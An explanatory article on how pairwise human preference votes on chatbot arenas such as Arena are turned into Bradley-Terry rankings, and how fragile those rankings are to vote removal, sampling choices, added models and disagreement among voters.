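# How fragile are rankings built from pairwise human preference votes?

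## How pairwise votes become a ranking

Pairwise comparison ranks competitors when nobody can measure their quality directly. People choose the better of two competitors at a time, and a statistical model turns their choices into one score for each competitor. The usual model dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and the Elo ratings of chess players use nearly the same mathematics. Since 2023 the method has become a common way to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

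Websites that collect such votes on AI models are called arenas. The largest is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Consumers, investors and technology companies treat its rankings as a credible sign of quality, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026). Such a ranking is fragile if small changes in the votes, the voters or the field of competitors would reorder the models. How likely that is depends a good deal on how the arena turns votes into a ranking.

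### From prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast when the visitor can already see the names don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote.

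Voters compare two answers instead of scoring each one. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform's methods, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) preferred comparisons because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Later data support that choice, since voters became harder to please but went on preferring the same models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

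Arena removes some votes before it computes the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that discards surplus copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and another that discards conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It then fits all the models' scores jointly to the remaining votes. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new model enters the public list once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

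### The Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model each competitor i has a single score, s_i. The chance that i wins a vote against j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of one unit gives the stronger side 73%, and a lead of two units gives it 88%. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so its unit is the log-odds unit. (Developers use the same formula to train reward models, networks that score answers during the training of other models.)

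The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Votes therefore cannot determine where the scale begins, and someone has to choose. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena for a time fixed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1,114 points and placed all the other models relative to it. A score of 1,500 therefore means nothing on its own, and scores from two different arenas are not comparable.

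The scores themselves are unknown, and the standard way to estimate them is maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each recorded vote, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record. The best-fitting scores are the ones that make this probability as large as possible. Computers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

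choose the scores that maximise Σ log P(winner beats loser), summed over all votes

With the fitted scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A won 60 of 100 votes against B, B won 60 of 100 against C, and A and C were never compared. The fitted gap between A and B is log(60/40), or 0.41 units, and the gap between B and C is the same. This puts A 0.81 units above C, which predicts that A would win 69% of votes between them. An arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without showing every pair thousands of times. The method assumes that one number per model is enough, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

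Arena's fit differs from this plain version in two ways. It weights each vote inversely to how often that pair of models occurs, so that the pairs shown most often do not dominate the result. It also adds terms for influences other than the quality of the models. One set adjusts for the style of the answers. In May 2026 Arena added two more for a new stream of votes, which came from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats. Voters there leaned towards the answer on the left, and towards models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

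The formula doesn't cover ties, so analysts must choose how to handle them. In a blog post also called *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS (2023), the research group that ran the site in its early years, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. The version of the calculation that Huang and colleagues reproduce uses the same relative weighting, counting a decisive vote twice and a tie as one win plus one loss. A tie therefore moves the two scores closer together, slightly lowering the favourite's. An analyst can also drop all ties and fit only the decisive votes. The votes from inserted comparisons contain no ties, because Arena uses only those in which the user picked a side.

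### What a gap in points means

Arenas usually convert scores to the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so one unit of its score equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points. Descriptions of Arena's method often give the rule as "multiply by 400 and add 1,000", which is correct for scores in base-10 logarithms. The added constant does not affect the order.

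| Gap in Elo points | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The differences at the top of the table are very small. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, Arena's first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the 20th. That corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or three points on average between neighbours. A model that leads its neighbour by three points should win about 504 of every 1,000 votes between them.

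### Online Elo and the order of votes

Chess federations do not refit every player's rating after each game. They use an online update, which changes only the ratings of the two players involved:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In the Elo update, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K scales the rating change. The update gives recent games more weight than old ones. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

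Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, with K set to 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings move to 1,016 and 984. B's win is then a mild upset, so it shifts each rating by slightly more than 16 points, and B finishes about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the two models equal scores in either order.

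In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 results between two models, shuffled them into different orders and recalculated the ratings each time. A model with a 60% chance of winning reliably ranked higher. When the chance was close to 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model on top, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings made them consistent with the true win rates. With human votes, ratings were also steady for two models that split the votes 64 to 36 but volatile for two that split them 51 to 49.

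Arena began with online Elo in 2023 and ran into the same instability. It first tried averaging over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. In December 2023 LMSYS announced the move to a Bradley-Terry fit, which gives a vote the same weight whether it came first or last. LMSYS argued that Arena has the full record of votes, so it doesn't need a running update, and that most models stay the same after release. The second point is only partly true, because a company can alter a hosted model without notice. For that reason LMSYS started to list dated versions of the same product separately. Vote order no longer affects Arena's scores. As Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*, people still call them "Elo scores", although they are Bradley-Terry scores on the Elo scale.

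### Confidence intervals and ranks

Another month's votes would have given slightly different scores, even with the same models and voters. The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary. From a record of N votes, a computer draws N votes at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some votes appear several times in the new record, and about 37% don't appear at all. The computer refits the scores to the new record and repeats this many times. The range containing the middle 95% of a model's scores is that model's 95% confidence interval. Arena used the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gives almost the same intervals with much less computation.

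The uncertainty in models' scores is large compared with the gaps between them. According to Hays and colleagues, each pair of models usually gets tens to hundreds of votes, and each model gets thousands to tens of thousands. For two evenly matched models, 200 direct votes leave the gap uncertain by about 48 points in either direction. Pooling votes across opponents reduces the uncertainty a great deal. With 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, a model's score would be uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, which is still more than twice the average gap between neighbours in the top twenty.

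There are two main ways to turn scores and intervals into a ranking. One is to sort the models by score and ignore the intervals. The other, which Chiang and colleagues set out in 2024, is to give each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Under this rule, several models can share first place. If the intervals are wide enough to hold for all models at once, the rule is unlikely to give any model a worse rank than its true one, but it may well give a model a better one.

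Arena now sorts by score. In November 2025 Arena announced a "raw rank" that follows the score and allows no ties, with a "rank spread" beside it that runs from the best to the worst position compatible with the intervals. The best position comes from the counting rule just described. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. A help page that Arena (2026) last updated in March lists the same columns, which fits the remark by Hays and colleagues that the platform allows no ties in rank. Four invented models show the difference:

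| Model | Score | Interval | Rank by counting intervals | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,495–1,505 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,496 | 1,491–1,501 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,488 | 1,483–1,493 | 2 | 3 | 2–4 |
| D | 1,480 | 1,476–1,484 | 3 | 4 | 3–4 |

A and B share first place under the older rule. Under the present one B is second, and only the rank spread in the last column shows that the order of A and B is uncertain. Under the definition in Arena's announcement, two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which would make A and C tied even though A's whole interval lies above C's. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, describes on its *Ranking* page an order based on the lower end of each interval, a rule that places models with few votes lower. So a claim that some change in the votes "moved a model by two places" depends on which rule produced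 the places.

### Three things "fragile" can mean

Confidence intervals measure random error, which is how much the results would vary if the same kind of people voted again on the same models. This error shrinks as votes accumulate.

A ranking can also depend on a few particular votes. Each bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the votes, but it does so at random, so it tends to drop votes for and against the leader in similar proportions. Huang and colleagues instead ask whether there is a small set of votes whose removal would change the order. A search for such a set can select votes that all helped the leader. A ranking can fail this test even if every vote was honest.

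A ranking also depends on who votes and which models compete. An interval computed from one crowd's votes doesn't show what a different crowd would prefer, and Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The competing models matter because one joint fit produces all the scores. Fleisig and colleagues show that votes between two other models, or the arrival of a new one, can change a model's rank.

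The causes of a gap between two models' scores can be hard to tell apart. In 2023 LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June version, which had replaced it, scored 1,152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: the site's users had changed over the summer, the March version had never faced the newer models, or people really did prefer the March version. LMSYS then put the March version back online, against the June version and other models, and after about 1,000 new votes its results were still strong. That counts against the first two explanations, though 1,000 votes is a small sample for a gap of 49 points.

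## How far theory says a single vote can move a ranking

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, so that every voter applies the same standard, votes are independent, and votes on the same pair differ only by chance. A ranking can be fragile even then, although real voters' different tastes cause further problems. Its fragility depends on how large the random error is in the gap between two scores and on how far a single vote can move that gap.

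### Votes needed to separate two models

Take n votes between models A and B, in each of which A wins with probability p. The standard error of the fitted gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

standard error of the gap = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

The product p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one model beats the other, measures how much information a vote gives about the gap between them. It is 0.25 when the models are evenly matched and 0.0475 when one of them wins 95% of the time, because the result is then easy to predict.

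By the usual convention, a gap is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 3.84 / (gap² × p(1 − p))

with the gap in log-odds units, each worth about 174 Elo points.

| True gap in Elo points | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 51,500 |
| 5 | about 18,600 |
| 20 | about 1,160 |
| 100 | about 50 |

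Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. With 18,600 votes, a true 5-point gap passes the test only about half the time, because random error shrinks the observed gap as often as it widens it. An 80% chance of passing takes about twice as many votes. Pairs of models on Arena usually have far fewer direct votes, so these alone cannot separate neighbouring models near the top of the ranking.

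The figure of 1.96 comes from assuming that random error follows a bell curve. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that it does for a pair of models chosen in advance, provided that there are many models and the votes connect them well. The result can fail when vote counts are very uneven. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain that scores settle slowly for models with few votes, and that this can slow the settling of scores for models with many.

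### What common opponents add

Votes involving other models also help to separate A from B. Han and colleagues calculate how much by treating the record of votes as an electrical network. Each pair of models that has met is a wire whose conductance is the number of votes between them times p(1 − p). The variance of the gap between A and B (its standard error squared) equals the resistance between them through the whole network.

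Suppose A and B have never been compared directly, but each has 1,000 votes against C, and all three are equally strong. The two wires have a conductance of 250 each. Joined end to end, they have a conductance of 125, the same as 500 direct votes between A and B. Ten such opponents in parallel are equivalent to 5,000 direct votes. They require 20,000 votes in total, so each vote counts a quarter as much as a direct vote for comparing A and B, but it also helps to place one of the ten opponents.

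As long as the statistical model holds, extra votes on any pair of models never make the gap between A and B less certain, for the same reason that adding a wire to an electrical network never raises the resistance between two points.

A model's information, I, is the sum of p(1 − p) over all its votes. In a well-connected network, the variance of the gap between A and B is close to 1/I for A plus 1/I for B. Han and colleagues prove a version of this for designs in which each pair meets at most once. Under this approximation, each model's score has a standard error of about 1/√I, whoever its opponents were.

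A model with 4,000 votes and p(1 − p) near 0.2 (contests that split roughly 72 to 28) has information of 800. Its score has a standard error of 0.035 units, or about 6 points. The gap between two such models has a standard error of 8.7 points, so a lead has to reach 17 points to be significant.

### The pull of one vote

Removing a vote changes the score by an amount that follows from how the fit works. Write y = 1 for a win and y = 0 for a loss. Maximum likelihood makes a model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the differences y − p add up to zero over its votes. If one vote goes, the remaining differences add up to −(y − p), and the score has to move until the sum is zero again. Raising the score by a small amount δ raises each p by about δ × p(1 − p), and so raises the predicted number of wins by δ × I. Hence

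change in score when a vote is removed ≈ −(y − p) / I

The numerator is the vote's surprise, the difference between what happened and what the fitted scores predicted. An expected result has almost no surprise, so deleting it changes almost nothing. An upset has a surprise close to 1. For the model with information of 800, the formula gives:

| Vote removed | Chance of that result | Change in score |
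|---|---|---|
| Loss to a much weaker model | 5% | +0.21 points |
| Loss to an equal | 50% | +0.11 points |
| Loss to a much stronger model | 95% | +0.01 points |
| Win over an equal | 50% | −0.11 points |

If this model trails the leader by 0.3 points, deleting two of its losses to much weaker models puts it in front. But a 0.3-point lead is only about a thirtieth of the gap's standard error, so any confidence interval for the gap would have included zero even before the deletion.

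A vote between the two rivals affects both their scores. Deleting a win by the leader over an evenly matched runner-up lowers the leader's score by 0.11 points and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. This narrows the gap by 0.22 points, about as much as deleting the most lopsided upset against a third model.

A tie counted as half a win has y = 0.5, so a tie with a much weaker opponent has nearly half the pull of a loss to that opponent. Where votes have different weights, as on Arena, a vote's pull is proportional to its weight, so a vote on a rarely shown pair has more pull than the same result on a frequently shown one.

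### Links through other models

The short formula holds the opponents' scores fixed. In the real fit they move too: deleting A's loss to C lowers C's score, which slightly changes what C's other results imply about everyone else. The full version handles all the scores at once:

change in all scores ≈ −H⁻¹ x (y − p), where H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

Here x is a column vector with +1 for the model whose result y records, −1 for its opponent and 0 for every other model. H sums over all votes, and one model's score stays fixed so that H has an inverse. The diagonal entries of H are each model's information, and the other entries link pairs of models. Keeping only the diagonal gives the short formula. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses this matrix form. The appendix of Huang and colleagues adds a factor of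 p(1 − p), which does not follow from the likelihood and would understate the influence of upsets.

The electrical picture also sets a ceiling on what one vote can do. If one unit of current enters the network at A and leaves at B, every model has a voltage. Deleting a vote between C and D changes the gap between A and B by the voltage difference between C and D times the vote's surprise. No two points in the network can differ in voltage by more than A and B do, and that largest difference is the variance of the gap. So, to a first approximation,

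size of the change in the gap ≤ (standard error of the gap)² × size of the surprise

In the example, the standard error of the gap is 0.05 units, so a single vote can move the gap by at most 0.0025 units, or 0.43 points. A direct vote between close rivals has a surprise of about one half, so it moves the gap by only about half that amount. Most votes between two other models move it far less, because A and B are linked to both of them in similar ways. The short formula therefore works well in a well-connected arena but poorly for a model that only a few votes link to the rest.

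### How the number of decisive votes grows

Dividing the lead by the pull of one vote gives the number of removals that erase it:

removals ≈ lead × I / size of the surprise

How fast the number of removals needed grows with the number of votes depends on the lead. If the lead stays fixed in points, the number of removals grows in proportion to I, and so to the number of votes. If the lead stays at 1.96 standard errors, it shrinks in points as votes accumulate, and the number of removals grows only with the square root of the number of votes. The next table extends the example, assuming that every deleted vote is a runner-up loss that had a 5% chance of happening.

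| Votes per model | Just-significant lead | Removals to erase it | Share of runner-up's votes | Removals to erase a 17-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 17 points | about 80 | 2.1% | about 80 |
| 16,000 | 8.5 points | about 165 | 1.0% | about 330 |
| 64,000 | 4.3 points | about 330 | 0.5% | about 1,320 |

The runner-up may not have 80 upset losses to remove. If it has a 5% chance of losing each vote against a very weak opponent, it would need about 1,600 such votes to collect 80 losses, and few models have that many. Once the upsets run out, a search has to remove losses that each move the ranking less. If it removed only losses to equally strong opponents, it would need about 160 removals instead of 80.

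More votes help a lot if one model really is better. They help much less if the top models are nearly equal, because however many votes an arena collects, some lead may have only just become statistically significant. The share of votes needed to reverse such a lead shrinks as the total grows.

The percentage of votes removed also depends on whether it is measured against one model's votes or the whole record. If 60 models have 4,000 votes each, the record contains 120,000 votes, because every vote involves two models. Eighty removals are 2% of the runner-up's votes but only 0.07% of the record. Most of the other votes have almost no effect on which model ranks first, so a tiny percentage of a large record can be less dramatic than it looks.

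Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, derive a more general rule that covers most standard statistical estimates. They define the noise of an estimate as its standard error times √N, where N is the number of data points. As N grows, the noise approaches a constant, while the standard error keeps shrinking. Deleting the most influential share α of the data can change the estimate by the noise times a factor that depends on α and on how the data points' influences are distributed. For α = 1% and influences that follow a bell curve, the factor is 0.0266. Deleting the most influential 1% therefore moves the estimate by 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 data points and by 27 with a million.

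Huang and colleagues mean this when they write, in the abstract of a 2026 keynote, that sensitivity "does not disappear as data accrues". Their statement is about deleting a fixed share of the data, and 1% of a million votes is 10,000 votes. It also holds when the statistical model is correct and the data contain no errors.

A single vote can usually change a result less than a single observation can in many other kinds of data. In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, Broderick and colleagues found that deleting one household reversed the sign of the estimated effect on business profit, and deleting 15 produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. One household can report an enormous profit or loss, but the surprise of a vote can never exceed 1, so no single vote can dominate in an arena where every model has many votes. In the example with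 4,000 votes per model, this limit means that at least 40 votes must be removed to overturn a just-significant lead, whichever way the votes went.

### Searching for the decisive votes

These estimates give roughly the number of votes it should take to change a ranking. Finding those votes by trial and error is impractical. A record of 50,000 votes contains 1.25 billion pairs, and deleting each pair in turn would take about 40 years at one second per refit.

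Broderick and colleagues avoid the search by sorting votes by their estimated influence. Their method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, gives every data point a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the quantity of interest changes as each weight falls. For a ranking, that quantity is the gap between two models' scores, and the matrix formula above gives the rates of change. The method assumes that the effects of deleting several votes add up, so it takes the worst set of 20 votes to be the 20 with the largest influence in the chosen direction. It then deletes those votes and refits the scores exactly.

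Huang and colleagues adapted the method to arenas. The top-k set changes only if some model inside it falls below some model outside it. Their procedure therefore checks such pairs one at a time, starting with the smallest gap, and stops at the first pair that flips. For each pair, it considers deleting votes between any two models. Checking both first place and the top five in a record of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop. Audits of public vote records have since used this method and variants of it.

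A flip found this way is certain, because the approximation is used only to choose which votes to delete, and the exact refit confirms that the order reverses. Anyone with the data can check it by deleting the same votes and refitting.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

If the refit doesn't reverse the order, some other set of the same size still might. The approximation is best for small deletions. In a simulated regression with 5,000 data points, Broderick and colleagues found it very good for deletions of up to about 2.5% of the data. But it can fail even for small deletions when data points hide one another's effects (masking).

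Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, produced masking in straight-line regression. They drew 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added a cluster of ten points far to the right, which pulled the fitted slope up to 0.52. Deleting all ten brings it back to −0.99. Deleting any one of them has little effect, though, because the other nine hold the line in place. When the method was used to find the ten points whose removal would change the slope most, it selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones, and the slope stayed positive after they were deleted.

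Something similar can happen when a model has very few votes. Suppose a new model has won eight votes and lost two, all against one opponent of known strength. Its fitted score is log(8/2), or 1.39 units, above the opponent's. Deleting either loss raises that to log(8/1), a gain of 0.69 units or 120 points. Deleting both leaves the model undefeated and without a finite score, because the likelihood keeps rising as the score goes up. Adding the two individual effects would instead predict a gain of 241 points. In general, finite scores exist only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Fang and colleagues trace this condition to a 1957 theorem by Lester Ford.

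Such an extreme case is unlikely on Arena because of its 1,000-vote threshold, but milder masking is still possible wherever a few votes provide most of the information about a model.

A slower, greedy method deletes one vote, refits, recalculates every influence and then chooses the next vote to delete. In regression tests by Huang, Burt and colleagues, it found the damaging set whenever there was a cluster of outliers, although specially constructed data can defeat it too. Huang and colleagues did not use it for arenas, because they wanted to show that fragile rankings exist, and one confirmed flip is enough to show that.

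The number of votes deleted in a confirmed flip is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number needed to cause it. Different searches can give very different limits. In a public record of 10,501 votes on web-development answers, Huang and colleagues changed the leader by deleting 18 votes, while the search by Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179.

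## What one ranking means when voters disagree

Two people can read the same pair of answers carefully and vote differently because one wants brevity and the other wants detail. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of how the population splits, but it doesn't remove this kind of disagreement.

Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always votes according to their ranking. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C in every vote. If an arena shows the three pairs equally often and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, B comes first, about 53 Elo points above A.

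| Pair | Actual share of votes won | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match the votes on all three pairs, and the fitted scores are wrong about every pair. If A usually beats B and B always beats C, a single score per model implies that A almost always beats C, but here A loses 40% of its votes against C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves the general result that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of voter groups, even if each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model.

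With a million votes, the confidence interval around B's lead would shrink to about plus or minus one point, but 60% of voters would still prefer A to B.

### Why the order follows average win rates

B comes first because it has the highest average win rate. It wins 40% of its votes against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. A averages 60% and C averages 20%. Sorting options by this average is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

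Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to the votes of people who disagree ranks models in Borda order, which is the order of votes won when all pairs are equally common. The proof uses the fact that maximum likelihood makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When all pairs are equally common, a model's predicted wins are the sum of its chances of beating each rival, and this sum rises with its score. A model with a higher score than another must therefore have won more votes.

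The result requires unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, the same mix of voters for every pair, and a score for each option that the fit can set freely. It still holds with ties if each counts as half a win. An arena gives each model its own score, but Arena's adjustments for style can move its order away from plain win rates. A reward model must also score answers nobody has voted on, so the result is only a guide for reward models.

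Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, despite disagreement, the fit ranks options by their average value to voters if individual tastes vary around that average independently and in the same way for every option. The example does not meet this condition, because voters disagree much more about A than about B.

### How a third model changes the order

If we remove C and fit the scores again, only the votes between A and B remain, and A leads B by 70 points. With C included, A was 53 points behind B, even though the voters' opinions of A and B were the same.

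In social choice theory, the study of voting rules, C is called an irrelevant alternative. Many theorists think the order of A and B should depend only on how voters compare those two, and the Borda count violates this. C helps B because every voter ranks B above C, while 40% rank C above A. Adding an identical copy of C would raise B's average win rate to 0.8 and leave A's at 0.6, so providers have a reason to choose carefully what they submit.

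If one set of scores described all voters, removing model C would change the gap between models A and B only through random error. Fleisig and colleagues looked for larger changes in about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They left out one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and compared the order of the remaining models with their order when all votes were included. Removing the most influential families moved a model by up to four places. Removing the same number of random votes reproduced some of these shifts, but not the boosts that some models got from the presence of the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families. The most influential individual model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had taken part in the most votes and whose presence lifted six others by one to three places.

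This is fairly good evidence that Arena's order depends on which models compete, although the comparison for single models used only five random removals each. It is weaker evidence of disagreement between voters, because models have different strengths, and a mix of coding and poetry prompts could produce the same effect even if all voters had identical tastes.

### How the choice of pairs changes the order

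The example assumed that the three pairs were equally common. If half of all votes are between A and B and a quarter are on each of the other pairs, A and B tie. If the share between A and B rises to 60%, with 20% on each of the others, A leads by 21 points. Uneven sampling can therefore change which one ranks first when voters don't share one standard, because no single set of scores matches the results for every pair and the fit gives more weight to the common pairs. When voters do share a standard, uneven sampling only makes some gaps more certain than others.

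Shirali and colleagues show that a small change in sampling can alter a ranking. In their example, two equally large groups with strong and conflicting tastes judge three answers, so the two leading answers split their direct votes 50.2 to 49.8. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited votes.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using real opinions. In a Pew survey, 5,101 Americans said on a four-step scale how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer, then calculated the Borda order. With uniform sampling, the third answer on the scale came first, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the answers changed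 the winner. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

Arenas sample some pairs more often than others. In 2024 LMSYS presented an algorithm that chose pairs to make the ranking settle faster. Arena's policy of April 2026 typically gives every public model the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments. It also requires at least one public model in each comparison, so two unreleased models are never compared with each other. The inverse weights in Arena's fit largely correct for unequal sampling, and in the example they would put B back in first place however often A and B were compared.

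Reweighting cannot provide votes for pairs of models that were never compared, such as a retired model and one released a year later. Giving every pair equal weight is not neutral either, because it ranks models by how they do against the average listed model, and that average changes whenever someone adds a weak model or retires an old one.

### Why votes may not reveal the groups

Ranking the models separately for each group of voters could remedy this, but pairwise votes may not contain enough information to identify the groups. If half of voters rank three models A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone voted by tossing a coin.

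Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for voters who each give their own weights to features of an answer, such as relevance and style. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every possible pair of answers splits evenly. Even an infinite number of voters doesn't help if each casts one vote. (Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit the result to "Qin et al.", but their reference leads to this paper.)

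Asking people to pick their favourite of three options can solve the problem. In the example, nobody in the two camps would pick B, but a third of coin-tossers would. Under mild conditions, including enough variety among the answers, choices among three options reveal the whole distribution of tastes. Collecting many varied votes from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features that matter to voters.

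Chidambaram and colleagues found a modest practical gain from three-way choices in a test on simulated users. The users had one of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes, and each user made a single choice. For each of the two opposed types, the best-matching model predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time after training on choices among three phrases, compared with 52% and 55% after training on choices between two. Models trained with the users' types known reached 76% and 77%.

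An even split can also come from voters who have no preference but must pick a side. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show which extra questions would separate the possible explanations. A "tie" button like Arena's lets voters report indifference. Telling fixed camps from random choice requires asking the same person about the same pair twice, because two different people disagree half the time in either case. One person's two votes always agree if voters belong to fixed camps, but differ half the time if everyone chooses at random.

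Arena collects few such repeats because it draws a new pair of models after every vote. Repeats are also less informative in practice than in the theory, which assumes that people judge afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first vote may repeat it and so seem to have a firmer opinion than they do.

### Majority rules and cycles

A more direct rule would rank one model above another if most voters prefer it. In the original example, most voters prefer A to each of its two rivals, which makes A the Condorcet winner. Adding or removing C doesn't affect A's majority over B.

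But there may be no such winner. If three equally large groups of voters rank the models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Raheja and Pochhi point out that preferences can also form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. A person might judge one pair of answers on accuracy and another on tone.

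Some majority-based rules give a result even when there is a cycle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests two of them for training on preference pairs. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many rivals they beat. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no rival would beat the pick more than half the time. In the three-group cycle, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie and the lottery gives each model a one-third chance. If C is removed, A wins outright under both rules, so the result between A and B still depends on whether a third model is included. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective one and respects unanimous preferences must either let irrelevant alternatives affect how two options rank or let a single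 voter dictate the result.

Arenas also have a practical reason to avoid majority rules, which use only the direct votes between two models. Neighbours near the top of Arena's ranking have too few direct votes to separate them, so most of their majority results would be close to random. With three equally good models, chance alone would produce a cycle about one time in four. A Bradley-Terry fit reduces this noise by also using votes against common opponents, but this lets other models influence how two models rank against each other.

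An arena can use more than one rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count and pairwise majorities can be calculated from the same vote shares. An arena could therefore mark the pairs where its ranking contradicts a clear majority of the direct votes, without collecting more votes.

### The case for the Borda order

B is a defensible winner in the original example because every voter ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of voters rank A last. A company choosing one assistant for all its staff may care more about broad acceptability than about winning every head-to-head comparison.

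Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel, which votes do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case in which 60% of voters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Nearly everyone values B at 3, and everyone values C at 2. A wins both its direct contests and has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B, but B wins the Borda count. A ranking by average value would be better here, but no method can always recover one from votes. For example, votes on switching to a new model split evenly whether half of voters gain 3 and half lose 1, or half gain 1 and half lose 3, but in the second case the switch is harmful on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang therefore warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that models trained on pairwise votes may not satisfy diverse users even on average.

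Critics sometimes blame the Borda count for problems that other voting rules share. Shirali and colleagues argue that the Borda count promotes mediocrity. In their example, one third of readers strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary wins the Borda count although it has the lowest average value. It also wins 50.3% of the votes against each of the others, so a majority rule would choose it too.

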